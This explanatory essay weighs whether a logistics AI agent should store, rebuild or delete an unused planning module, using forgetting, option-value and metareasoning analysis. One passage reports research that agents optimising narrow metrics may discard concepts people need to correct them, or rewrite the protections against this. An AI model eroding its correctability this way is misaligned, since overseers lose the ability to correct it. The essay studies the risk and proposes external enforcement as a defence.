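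The agent may not be able to archive the reasoning mode separately, because there may be no set of weights that does only the reasoning. A programmer can often lift one function out of an ordinary program. In *Hyperagents*, for example, the part of the program that improves the agent was separate code. Zhang and colleagues moved it to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, and it still worked. In a neural network, reading the problem, recalling facts and comparing options may all use the same weights. The agent can save a frozen copy of the whole network, which would include the reasoning along with everything else.

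Problems start when the agent trains the network further and only uses the fast mode. Suppose a very small network has two weights, *a* and *b*, both equal to 1. The fast mode is right when *a* + *b* = 2, and the planning mode is right when *a* = 1. Then the roads change, and the fast mode needs *a* + *b* = 4. Training on new deliveries reduces the error:

(*a* + *b* − 4)²

This error has the same slope for both weights, so they rise together until *a* = *b* = 2. The fast mode is right again, but the planning mode is now wrong, although no training example involved planning.

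Setting *a* = 1 and *b* = 3 would have worked for both modes, and training would have reached those values if the data had included some planning problems. With deliveries alone, the error is zero at either pair of values, so nothing in the training preserves the planner.

Machine-learning researchers call this effect catastrophic forgetting and have known about it since the 1980s. A real network has billions of weights and more ways to fit new data without disturbing old skills, so the loss can be small. The size of the loss depends on how much the agent trains the network and how much the new task overlaps with the old one. A network may also relearn a skill faster than it first learned it, so a planner that fails after training is not necessarily gone.

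Coding agents show something similar when they edit themselves. In the logs He analysed, a typical edit fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6 that the agent could solve before. Some of these changes were due to chance, because the system tested each agent only once. In another of He's experiments, small language models revised their own instructions after seeing a mistake. When the instructions had no planted errors, revisions that fixed the mistake lowered the overall score, mostly by rewriting a line that controlled the length and format of every answer. All the answers shared that line, much as both modes share the weight *a*.

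Skills can also survive without practice. Zhang and colleagues ran their system on Python tasks alone and compared the resulting agent with one that had practised in all the test's languages. The Python agent did slightly better on Python and worse on the other languages, though it still did much better on those than the starting agent. The underlying model was fixed in all these experiments, so they don't show how fast a reasoning mode would fade if a company trained only the fast mode.

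Some of the fading may happen even where the two modes share nothing. Many training methods use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step so that weights stay large only if the data keeps pushing them up. A weight that starts at *w*₀ and gets no such push has this value after *t* steps:

*w*₀(1 − *ηλ*)^*t*

Here *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and *λ* is the strength of the decay. With typical values of 0.0001 and 0.1, the weight loses one part in 100,000 at each step and halves after about 69,000 steps. Companies often train large models for that many steps, but the weekly updates to a routing policy would be much shorter.

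Genes that an organism no longer uses decay for a similar reason. Natural selection removes harmful mutations from genes that matter, but mutations in an unused gene do no harm, so they can build up. If one copy in a million gets a disabling mutation each generation, half the copies will still work after about 700,000 generations. One explanation for eyeless cavefish is that they lost their eyes through this kind of decay. A gene that loses one function lasts longer if it has another, because selection still preserves it. Likewise, further training will tend to preserve the parts of the planner that the fast mode also needs.

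The comparison is misleading about speed. Mutations are random and rare, but training changes many weights at once and adjusts them all for the new task, so it could ruin an agent's unused planner in an afternoon.

An agent can keep its unused planner through further training in three ways. It can include old planning problems in each round of training, which takes some computation every time. It can leave the original weights alone, train a small add-on for the new deliveries, and remove the add-on when it needs the planner. The simplest way is to save a copy of the whole network before training starts.

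### A recipe for rebuilding

An agent could delete the finished planner and keep instructions for making another. For a short search algorithm such as A*, this is the same as keeping a copy, because the code is the planner. Instructions are also an excellent substitute for stored chess tablebases, because the generating program produces the same tables every time.

A planner produced by training is harder to reproduce. The recipe has to include the training code, the data, the settings, any model that the training started from and any simulator that the planner practised in. The recipe may be much larger than the planner. If the logistics planner was trained on 20 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) at about four bytes each, the data would take up 80 terabytes, compared with one terabyte for the weights. The agent could save space by keeping only a list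 of the data's sources, but then the recipe would depend on other people keeping the data.

If something needed to rebuild a planner is no longer available, the rebuild has to use a substitute. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* describes a common case, in which a developer has trained a custom version of a company's model and the company then retires the original. The custom version usually disappears too, and the developer has to start again on a newer model. Even if the developer still has every example and setting, the result will be different because the new model has different knowledge and tendencies. Anyone repeating Zhang and colleagues' SWE-bench experiment without Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have the same problem.

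Even with every ingredient, training usually involves chance, because it starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order. The agent can repeat those random choices exactly if it saves the seed, the number from which a computer generates them. Rounding is harder to repeat. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Processors working in parallel may add their results in a different order each time, and training can amplify tiny differences over many thousands of steps. If the planner learns by trying actions, a small difference can also change which action it tries next, and so the data it learns from.

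The result may still be about as good. Zhang and colleagues ran their system three times on Polyglot, with a language model that chose its words partly at random. The average score was 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The scores are fairly consistent, but agents with similar scores don't necessarily solve the same tasks. If two agents each solved 20 tasks out of 50 and their successes were unrelated, they would have only 8 in common on average. Real agents would share more, because some tasks are easy for both, but one could still fail at the task somebody wanted the other for.

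If the agent kept the planner only to have something that can plan, a rebuilt planner with the same average skill is good enough. But if the company had tested the old planner for two years and knew which of its plans to trust, it would have to test the new one from the beginning.

A recipe is also harder to check than a frozen copy. An agent can test a frozen copy by loading it and giving it a few old problems, but it can fully test a recipe only by rebuilding the planner. It might not notice a missing file or a dead link until the port strike, when it faces weeks of training and has only its heuristics to manage the work.

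A recipe is therefore more useful alongside a frozen copy than in place of one. With the recipe, the agent could replace a damaged copy or train a more up-to-date planner. People who download published weights usually get only the copy. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* lists the model's weights as available and its training code as missing, so outsiders can run and adjust the model but can't reproduce xAI's training.

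### Cost, speed and fidelity

For a planner the size of the logistics agent's, the three forms compare roughly as follows. The middle row assumes that the planner and the routing policy share one network.

| Form | Storage cost | Speed of recall | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | Low: one terabyte of disk for each copy | Minutes, if hardware and working software are available | The same planner, without anything learned since |
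| Planner switched off inside a working network | Almost nothing extra, plus the cost of any practice during training | Immediate | Exact until the network gets more training, then uncertain |
| Recipe for rebuilding | Very low for code alone, but possibly tens of terabytes with the data | Probably weeks or months | A similar planner at best, unless every ingredient survives and every step is repeatable |

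## When storage is worth more than deletion

The agent could pay the $23 monthly storage fee for years and never use the planner. Whether it should pay depends on how much the option to retrieve the planner is worth.

### If storage cost nothing

Suppose that storage is free. Without a copy of the planner, an agent facing a port strike has to choose the best action its heuristics can find. With a copy, it can take that same action or retrieve the planner. Write *V*₀ for the expected utility of the best action without the planner and *V*₁ for the expected utility of retrieving it. The copy adds:

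max(*V*₁ − *V*₀, 0)

The gain from storage is never negative. On an ordinary day retrieval isn't worth the trouble, so the agent ignores the copy and loses nothing. During a strike, *V*₁ may be much higher than *V*₀. Since the gain in each situation is zero or positive, the average across situations can't be negative. Decision theorists call this a dominance argument, because storage does at least as well as deletion in every situation and better in some.

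The argument assumes an ideal agent that can tell when to ignore the planner. It also assumes that the agent will still have the same goals when it retrieves the planner, and that the copy has no other effects. Someone might steal the copy, for example, which was Haggstrom's worry about model weights. Real storage also uses resources, so the agent has to weigh them against the benefit.

### Waiting for news

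Economists first worked out the value of keeping an option open when studying decisions about wilderness. A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still flood it for a reservoir next year, but it cannot restore the wilderness after flooding it. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in the same year, showed that this asymmetry gives preservation an extra value if the government will learn more later. This is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

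The logistics agent could face the same kind of choice. Suppose that maintaining the planner costs $24,000 a year, and that in a year the company will learn whether it has won a contract to deliver on an island it has never served. It has a 10% chance of winning. The planner would be worth $400,000 in the second year if the company wins the contract, and nothing if it doesn't. If the agent has to decide today for both years, keeping the planner has an expected benefit of $40,000 and costs $48,000, so deletion is better by $8,000.

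If the agent can decide again after the news, it pays for the second year only if the company wins the contract. Keeping the planner for now is then worth:

0.1 × ($400,000 − $24,000) − $24,000 = $13,600

The news raises the value of keeping the planner from −$8,000 to $13,600, so the quasi-option value is $21,600. The news doesn't change the value of deleting the planner, because an agent that has already deleted it can't act on the news.

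Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that quasi-option value differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. In this example, the value of information is only $13,600, because without the news the agent would have deleted the planner and got zero. Some of his conclusions change when development can be partial, but that matters less here because the agent has to keep the whole planner or none of it.

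### Mothballed ships

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses how quasi-option value relates to the option value in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on business investment. One of the book's models covers a firm that can run a plant, mothball it, restart it or scrap it. A firm that mothballs a plant puts it in dormant storage, stopping production but paying for enough maintenance to be able to start again.

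In *Oversupply of Offshore Drilling Rigs and Optimal Strategy*, Martin and Brandão applied the model to drillships, which drill for oil in deep water. A large one earned about $620,000 a day at the end of 2012 and $200,000 by the end of 2016. By December 2018, owners had laid up 52 of the world's 109 working or idle drillships.

In the model, running a ship costs $125,000 a day and keeping it laid up costs $15,000 a day. Restarting it costs $60 million, scrapping it brings in about $30 million, and a new one costs $346.5 million. The owner should lay up a working ship if the daily rate falls below about $69,000, and scrap a laid-up ship if it falls below about $61,000. The owner should restart a laid-up ship only once the rate rises to about $203,000, and build a new one only once it reaches $384,000.

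The average rate at the time was $113,750, after allowing for days without work. At that rate, a working ship should keep working, even though it loses over $11,000 a day, and a laid-up ship should stay laid up, because switching is expensive and the rate may soon reverse. Economists call this hysteresis: the best choice depends on what the owner is already doing as well as on the rate. An agent that has just retrieved its planner should likewise wait until the strike is clearly over before storing it again.

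Laying up a drillship is only narrowly better than scrapping it. According to Martin and Brandão, scrapping becomes the better choice if upkeep rises from about $5.5 million to $7 million a year, if restarting costs more than about $85 million, or if the proceeds from scrapping approach $55 million. A year's upkeep is about 1.6% of the price of a new ship, while a year's storage for a planner that would cost $1 million to replace is less than 0.03% of its replacement cost. Deleting the planner also frees only some disk space, with no scrap value. The case for storing a planner is therefore much stronger, provided that it still works.

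Mothballing also needs an uncertain market. In the drillship model, it is worthwhile only when the volatility of daily rates exceeds about 30% a year. If rates hardly moved, an unprofitable ship would probably stay unprofitable, and its owner would be paying upkeep for nothing. Guerra, Kort and colleagues (2018), in *Hysteresis due to irreversible exit*, similarly find that when a firm can either mothball or leave the market for good, mothballing is optimal only if both the upward trend in prices and the uncertainty about them are large enough.

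Guerra and colleagues find that when mothballing can be optimal, there is a range of prices at which the firm should keep producing at a loss. It should exit if the price falls further and mothball the plant if the price rises enough. A higher price presumably favors mothballing because it makes recovery likely enough to justify paying for upkeep. For the logistics agent, unpredictable work is the equivalent of a volatile price. If the agent were certain to make the same deliveries forever, it could delete the planner, though it would save only $23 a month.

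### Storing or recomputing

Cloud customers face a related choice about data. In 2009, Adams, Long and colleagues, in *Maximizing Efficiency By Trading Storage for Computation*, compared the cost of storing a result with the cost of computing it again if someone needs it:

storage cost = cost per bit × bits stored

recomputation cost = (computation cost + miss penalty) × likelihood of reuse

The storage cost also grows with time. The miss penalty is what the customer loses because the result isn't available when needed.

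In one example, a company might need five terabytes of data at some point over ten years. Storing the data costs $90,000. Recomputing it takes 100 machines five days and costs $5,000, and the company loses $20,000 each time the data isn't ready when needed. With a 50% chance of reuse each year, the company can expect five uses. Recomputing for all five costs $25,000 if the company always has five days' warning, much less than storage, but $125,000 including losses if it never does. Warning time can therefore matter more than the price of disks or processors.

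Their storage price works out at 15 cents per gigabyte per month. At 2.3 cents, ten years of storage would cost $13,800, and a company with no warning should store the data if it expects even one use. (Computing has become cheaper too, so the real shift is smaller.)

Storing the logistics planner for ten years costs $2,760. If not having the planner when it was needed would cost $1 million, storage would be cheaper whenever the chance of needing it in those ten years was above about 0.3%. But this comparison ignores the risk that the stored copy will not work.

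### A model of one emergency

A small model can include that risk. The derivation here is new, but it uses only standard methods for valuing uncertain future payments. Suppose the agent will need the planner once, at an unknown time. In the model:

- *λ* is the chance per month that the need arises, so the average wait is 1/*λ* months.
- *M* is what the agent loses if it has no planner at that point. This is either the damage from managing without one or the cost of rebuilding it (including losses during the rebuild), whichever is smaller.
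- *R* is the cost of trying to retrieve the stored planner, which the agent pays whether or not the attempt works.
- *s* is the monthly cost of storage and upkeep.
- *δ* is the rate at which the chance of successful retrieval decays, so that after *t* months the chance is *e*^(−*δt*).
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, which makes later costs and benefits count for less.

A dollar that the agent will pay when the need arises is worth, on average, *λ*/(*r* + *λ*) dollars today. If the dollar also depends on the copy still working, the decay rate acts like extra discounting, and the figure falls to *λ*/(*r* + *λ* + *δ*). Paying *s* every month until the need arises costs *s*/(*r* + *λ*) in today's money. Storing the planner instead of deleting it is therefore worth:

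*λM*/(*r* + *λ* + *δ*) − *λR*/(*r* + *λ*) − *s*/(*r* + *λ*)

The agent should store the planner if this is positive. Multiplying by (*r* + *λ*)/*λ* gives a simpler test:

*M*(*r* + *λ*)/(*r* + *λ* + *δ*) > *R* + *s*/*λ*

With no decay, the left side is just *M*, so the agent should store the planner if the loss it would avoid is greater than the cost of retrieving it plus the average cost of storing it until retrieval.

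Suppose *M* is $1,000,000, *R* is $5,000 and *s* is $20, which is roughly the price of a terabyte. The need arises once in ten years on average, so *λ* is 1/120. The discount rate is 0.5% a month. The chance of successful retrieval halves every two years, so *δ* is about 0.029. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the half-life of a stored planner.

The loss the agent can expect to avoid is worth about $197,400 today. Retrieval costs about $3,100 and storage $1,500, so storing the planner is worth about $193,000. Without decay, the avoided loss would be worth $625,000, but the average wait is ten years and the copy's half-life is two, so the copy would still work in 22% of cases.

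The agent could pay for upkeep, such as test runs and repairs. If $2,000 a month stopped the decay completely, storage would be worth about $470,000, even though the upkeep would cost $150,000 in today's money. Upkeep that stopped the decay would be worth buying at up to about $5,700 a month. At the earlier hardware price of $120 an hour, $2,000 would buy about 16 hours and leave nothing to pay for anyone's time.

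| Change to the example | Value of storing the planner |
|---|---|
| None | $193,000 |
| Storage is free | $194,000 |
| Storage costs ten times as much | $179,000 |
| Retrievability halves every year | $113,000 |
| Retrievability halves every four years | $295,000 |
| Upkeep of $2,000 a month stops the decay | $470,000 |

Free storage would add only $1,500 to the value of keeping the planner, while doubling the planner's half-life would add over $100,000. At least with numbers like these, an agent has little to gain from looking for cheaper disks.

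Keeping the planner ready on reserved hardware would be a mistake. At $12,500 a month, the low estimate from earlier, the hardware would cost $937,500 in today's money. That is more than the $625,000 the planner could save even if it never decayed and cost nothing to retrieve.

The same formula also covers sudden failure, where the copy works perfectly until a software update breaks it, as long as such an update is equally likely in any month. With a two-year half-life, the average time until the break is about 35 months. If the planner would help in more than one emergency, the model understates its value.

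### Where deletion wins

Deletion becomes better as the need gets rarer or the possible loss gets smaller. This table uses the other values from the example but leaves out upkeep. A negative number means the agent would do better to delete the planner than to store it until it is needed.

| Average wait for the need | *M* = $1,000,000 | *M* = $100,000 | *M* = $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $706,000 | $66,200 | $9,300 |
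| 10 years | $193,000 | $15,100 | −$700 |
| 100 years | $19,900 | −$1,700 | −$3,700 |
| 1,000 years | −$1,600 | −$3,800 | −$4,000 |

If the possible loss is $1 million, storage is worth more than deletion unless the planner is needed less than about once in 600 years. When it is needed once in ten years, deletion is worth more if the loss is below about $23,400.

Even these figures are too favourable to deletion, because the agent can store the planner now and delete it later. A new copy almost certainly works, so the first few months of storage are the most valuable. If *p* is the chance that the copy still works, another month is worth paying for as long as:

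*λ*(*Mp* − *R*) > *s*

In the main example, this holds for about 14 years. It also changes three of the six negative entries in the table. With a $20,000 loss and a ten-year wait, for instance, the agent should store the planner for nearly three years and then delete it. The agent should delete a working planner immediately only if *s* is greater than *λ*(*M* − *R*). With a $1 million loss and $20 storage, that requires the need to arise less than once in 4,000 years.

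No agent could establish from its own records that a need is that rare. Adams and colleagues point out that the likelihood of reuse is perhaps the most important number in the comparison and can be very hard to estimate. Suppose the logistics agent has gone a year without needing its planner. This is weak evidence that the need is rare, because even a need that arose every four months on average would be absent for a whole year about 5% of the time. By the same standard, ruling out a need that arises once in ten years would take 30 years without it, and the work could change during that time.

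A small *M* is a more realistic reason to delete the planner. If the company can rent an equally good one at short notice, it loses little by deleting its own. In the main example, if *M* is below about $7,400, deleting the planner immediately is right even though the agent could have waited. The company would have to be confident that it could rent one during a strike, when its competitors may want one too.

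The cost of a replacement may also fall over time. In the formula, a falling *M* has the same effect as faster decay. If *M* is the price of a replacement and it halves every year, storing the planner is worth about $79,000 instead of $193,000. Paying $2,000 a month for upkeep until the need arises would then be about $37,000 worse than deleting the planner. An agent that expects better planners to become cheap should probably keep a copy on disk but spend very little on upkeep. If *M* is instead the damage from a strike that would be over before any replacement arrived, cheaper replacements make no difference.

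In the main example, storing the planner until it is needed is worthwhile if storage costs no more than about $2,600 a month. Disk space in a data centre costs far less than that, but the scarce space on a small device such as a drone may be worth more.

### Counting only immediate gains

An agent that made these calculations would usually keep its planner. A simpler agent might accept any change to itself that brings an immediate gain. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, analyse such a rule. Their agent makes a change if and only if it can prove that:

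*u*(after the change) > *u*(before the change)

The utility *u* can include accuracy, running costs or other things, but the agent calculates both sides from the limited evidence it has at the time.

Suppose the logistics agent follows this rule, *u* is its profit on the current month's deliveries, and there is no strike. The agent moves the planner from reserved hardware to disk because that saves $12,500 a month. It then deletes the copy because that saves another $20 and affects no deliveries, and so loses an option worth $193,000. Wang and colleagues also allow a version that picks the change with the largest gain. An agent using that version would delete the planner without storing it first, because deletion saves $12,520. Under either version, the agent would refuse to pay for upkeep, since a test run costs money and earns nothing in the current month.

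The agent could also avoid this mistake without looking further ahead. With a 1 in 120 chance of needing the planner each month, a working copy is worth about $8,300 in the coming month alone. The agent overlooks this because *u* measures how it does on its current deliveries, and none of them involves a strike. If *u* included the planner's expected benefit in possible emergencies, the same rule would keep the planner.

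Adams and colleagues describe a similar gap in knowledge between cloud providers, who know what storage costs, and their customers, who know what missing data would cost. Inside an agent, a routine that manages disk space could have an exact figure for the space the planner takes up but no information about strikes.

Older work on self-modification contrasts immediate utility with the value of the whole future. According to *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), an agent that maximises its utility at each moment has an incentive to modify itself, but an agent that considers the effects of modification and judges the future by its current utility function does not. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard considers an agent that modifies itself only if this strictly increases its total expected value, and reports a proof that an optimal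 agent of this kind never modifies itself. His agent has unlimited resources, so it would have no reason to replace a slow planner. The logistics agent does have a reason, but it should still judge the change by its total expected value. Deleting the copy saves $1,500 of storage in today's money and gives up about $194,000 of expected benefit.

Wang and colleagues' main theorem concerns a different danger of the immediate-gain rule, which is that an agent may keep expanding the range of models it can learn. They measure this range by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the models can label in every possible way. If the range can grow without limit, no fixed amount of data is enough to guarantee that what the agent learns will hold for new cases. They prove that this guarantee is possible if and only if the VC dimension of all the models the agent could reach, taken together,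 has a limit. Removing a planner makes an agent smaller, so the theorem is not a reason to avoid removing one.

One of the paper's smaller results is that an agent loses the ability to learn some problems if it moves from an ordinary computer to a machine with a fixed, limited memory. Cutting back can therefore damage an agent's ability to learn, but the result concerns working memory and doesn't show whether a stored planner is valuable.

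The proposed safeguard would protect the planner by accident. It allows a change only if the new version makes clearly fewer errors on test data and stays under a cap on capacity. Neither deleting an idle planner nor moving it to disk reduces errors on ordinary deliveries, so the agent could not do either, even to save money. A safeguard designed for this problem would have to allow changes that cut costs while checking that the agent can still recover what it has removed.

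A later, mostly conceptual paper by the same researchers, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), comes closer to such a check. It argues that an agent pursuing a narrow measure of success may discard internal concepts that look redundant but that people might later need to correct it. It proposes setting aside capacity for learning from corrections, so that the agent's ordinary optimisation cannot use it up. The experimental support is weak. In a small artificial test, the benefit of a correction fell from 0.0050 to 0.0044 after extra training, but each figure had a spread of more than 0.003.

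The reserve is for accepting corrections and an archived planner is for solving unusual problems, but a rule that counts only current performance would class both as waste. A designer could protect the archive in the same way as the reserve, by exempting it from routine efficiency cuts. Wang and colleagues point out that this protection fails if the agent can rewrite it, and suggest enforcing it from outside the agent, for example through hardware limits or a separate approval system.

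## Recognising when the planner is needed

A stored planner only helps if the agent can tell when its heuristics can't handle a case. The logistics agent's routing policy always outputs a next stop, however unusual the delivery. The clearest evidence that the stop is a bad choice would be a better plan from the planner, but the planner is switched off. The agent has to find the mistake some other way, or spend compute running the planner without knowing whether there is a mistake.

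### Playing with and without search

Games are a good place to measure how much an agent loses by relying on heuristics, because researchers can run the same network with its search on or off. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, trained a network to imitate its own tree search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested the network alone in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, playing whichever move it rated most likely. It reached an Elo rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the full program. On that scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The network alone was still a strong player, rated close to the 3,144 of an earlier AlphaGo that had used search to beat the European champion.

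Newer results support the same conclusion. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that, in the card game Legends of Code and Magic, a network with search won 51.35% of 10,000 games against the champion program, while the same network without search won 26.8%.

The apparent size of the loss depends on the opponent. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) tested networks that play Connect Four and Othello without search. Against random moves, they won over 99% of Connect Four games and about 87% of Othello games. Against a program that searched, they lost all 1,600 games. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski note in *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) that one search-free chess program was rated 2895 against people playing fast games online but 2299 in a tournament of chess engines.

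Miłosz and colleagues also explain why a network that imitates a search may do worse than its training scores suggest. The network learned from games played by a player that searched. Without search it plays a little worse, so it reaches positions that were rare in those games. The routing policy has the same problem if it learned from a log in which the planner made every decision. A few poor choices could leave vans where the planner would never have left them.

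The gap widens on unfamiliar problems. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network to copy Stockfish's moves in ordinary chess, then entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish that still searched. The tournaments included Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, and Horde, in which one side has 36 pawns and no king.

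| Game | Legal moves | Place out of six | Rating compared with the level 2 engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 99.92% | 3rd | 115 points higher |
| Chess960 | 99.36% | 5th | 124 points lower |
| Horde | 95.96% | 6th | 360 points lower |

The network went from third place to fifth while its share of legal moves fell by about half a percentage point. Checking only whether each move was legal would not have revealed the decline. On artificial boards with up to 15 knights, 90% of its moves were legal but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice, compared with 56% on ordinary positions. Comparing the network with people would not have revealed the Chess960 problem either, because its online rating was about the same there as in standard chess. Mészáros and colleagues suspect this is because people also rely on patterns and memorised openings. Human dispatchers who rely on the same patterns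 as the routing policy might likewise see nothing wrong with its routes.

A planner can do worse than a trained policy on familiar problems. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested programs that steer a dot through a doorway to a goal. With plenty of good training data and a fixed layout, five learned policies succeeded in 86% to 100% of trials and a planner in 79.6%. On maze layouts absent from the training data, the planner did best.

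A planner also needs the relevant facts. *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (2026) tested a card-game search that had to guess the hidden cards. It won at most 26% of games against an expert program and lost to the trained policies, despite taking one to two seconds per move, compared with 0.0003 seconds for the policy. A version that could see the hidden cards won up to 85%. Search guided by a weak network can also repeat the network's mistakes. In one comparison in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025), 100 simulations per move raised a chess network's rating only from 1467 to 1469. The agent should therefore look for cases where the planner would do better than the policy, because the planner may also do badly where the policy does.

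### The value of computation

Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a way to decide whether more thinking is worthwhile. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) puts their definition, the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs the computation and continues optimally, minus the cost of computing. For a single run of the planner, this is:

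value of computation = expected value of the action chosen afterwards − expected value of the action it would choose now − cost of computing

If this is positive for some available computation, the agent should compute; otherwise, it should act. Choosing what to compute in this way is called metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning.

Suppose an hour of planning has a 1% chance of improving today's delivery schedule by $5,000 and otherwise changes nothing. The expected improvement is $50. If the planner is already running on hardware that costs $35 an hour, the value of the computation is $15. If the agent has to rent hardware at $120 an hour to retrieve the planner, the value is −$70.

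The 1% is the hardest number to get. A planner in regular use keeps producing new comparisons between its plans and the policy's. Its search also provides evidence about whether to keep searching. For example, if the best plan keeps changing, more searching is probably worthwhile. A dormant planner provides neither, so the agent has to rely on comparisons from before it stored the planner, when the work may have been different.

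The exact value of a computation is usually too hard to calculate. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes a common shortcut, which counts only the improvement the agent would get if it acted immediately after the next computation. In *Selecting Computations* (2012), Hay, Russell and colleagues show that an agent using this shortcut tends to stop computing too early, because it often takes several computations to change a decision. They also prove that whenever computing is worthwhile according to the shortcut, it is also worthwhile under the optimal rule.

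The shortcut fails if the agent treats loading the planner as a separate step. Loading costs money and doesn't change any decision by itself, so its one-step value is always negative and the agent never loads the planner. The agent can avoid this by treating loading and an hour of planning as one computation.

Hay and colleagues also prove an easier-to-use upper limit on the average number of computations under the optimal rule, which is the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. If knowing the best schedule for certain would gain the company $600 on average, and each run costs $120, the agent should average no more than five runs. If perfect information is worth less than $120, the agent should leave the planner in storage.

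### How much effort to spend on the decision

Metareasoning, or reasoning about what to compute, also uses computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) describes a proof that, for a general class of problems, optimal metareasoning is harder than solving the original problem. Sezener expects that perfect metareasoning would often do worse than none, because it uses up the computation it was meant to save, while a limited amount can do better than either.

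Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, studied how to divide the time. They split the total into three parts:

*t* = *t*ₑ + *t*ₘ + *t*ₘₘ

Here *t*ₑ is the time spent solving the problem, *t*ₘ is the time spent working out how to solve it, and *t*ₘₘ is the time spent deciding how to divide time between the two. If the aim is to finish as soon as possible, the agent should keep preparing until one more second of preparation would save only one second of solving.

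For the logistics agent, *t*ₘ includes any check on whether a delivery needs the planner. Even if it never makes a mistake, a check that costs a hundredth of a cent uses up a fifth of what the planner would save on an average delivery after a year. The agent therefore needs a very cheap check for every delivery and can reserve more careful checks for the few that look suspicious.

The agent can also do some of the metareasoning in advance. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* mentions a method by Russell and Wefald for precompiling parts of it, so that a system can quickly estimate what a computation would achieve. A good time to do this is before storing the planner, while the agent can still use it to work out which changes in the world would make the routing policy's choices wrong.

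### Models that learn when to reason

Some language models have learned to make a similar decision. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model to begin each response by choosing between a quick answer, brief reasoning and long reasoning. The model chooses before doing any reasoning on the problem, much as the routing policy has to judge a delivery without the planner.

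| Test | Change in average answer length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition problems like those in training | 41% shorter | 78.2%, compared with 79.6% before training |
| GSM8K, easier school problems | 76% shorter | Higher than models trained to give only brief answers of similar length |
| AIME, much harder competition problems | 12% shorter | About what fixed amounts of reasoning achieve at that length |

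The model mostly gave quick answers to the easiest MATH-500 problems and reasoned at length on the hardest, without being given the difficulty ratings. Kassenaar and colleagues report that two methods from 2025, AdaptThink and AutoThink, roughly halved the length of answers without losing accuracy. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026) describes a method that trains only the first token, which starts the reasoning. A trigger for a planner could therefore add very little to an agent.

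These models had an advantage over the logistics agent because, during training, they tried different amounts of reasoning and received feedback on whether each answer was right. But without special measures, training tends to settle on a single mode, a failure called routing collapse. A mode with a slight advantage gets used more, so training reinforces it more, until the model stops using the others. Kassenaar and colleagues prevented this by forcing the model to use every mode early in training, limiting the length of the shorter modes and adjusting the training signal when one mode became too common.

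The first attempt failed on Countdown, a number puzzle. Extra reasoning solved almost no puzzles that brief reasoning couldn't, so the model had nothing to learn from and settled on one mode within 30 to 50 training steps. A trigger trained on a year of ordinary deliveries would probably also settle on one mode, leaving the planner off, because the planner would hardly ever have done better. The agent would need to add examples in which the planner matters, such as simulated port closures.

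More reasoning also helps little when the model has misread the situation. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) reports no clear link between reasoning length and accuracy on tests that depend mainly on seeing an image correctly. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that raising the reasoning effort barely changed accuracy on questions about what other people believe, and that limiting it sometimes helped. If the routing policy has labelled a flooded district as heavy traffic, the agent should give the planner the original sensor data and weather reports instead of that label.

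### Four triggers

The agent could retrieve the planner when it sees unfamiliar input, when performance falls, on a fixed schedule or when somebody asks. There seem to be no published tests of these triggers on a stored planner, so the strengths and weaknesses described here are inferred from the evidence on heuristics and search.

The agent can detect unfamiliar input by comparing each delivery with those in the policy's training data. This takes little computation and can work before any harm occurs, but it produces false alarms. Suppose one delivery in 100,000 needs the planner, and the check flags all of these but also one in 1,000 of the rest. The agent then gets about 100 false alarms for each real case. If catching each real case saves $50, a planner on hardware that costs $120 an hour would have to review about 240 flagged deliveries an hour to cover its cost. A looser check produces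 fewer false alarms but misses more real cases, as in Jaber and Jaber's experiment with support tickets. No version of this check can detect a change in something the agent doesn't measure.

Falling performance can expose problems that nobody anticipated. The company already records late parcels and fuel use, so monitoring them takes almost no extra work. But some harm has to happen before the figures change, and a slow decline can look like normal variation. The figures may also measure the wrong thing. If the policy's score counts vans that reach their next stop on time, a van that arrives promptly at a closed port counts as a success. The records also wouldn't show that the company could have saved money by opening a second depot.

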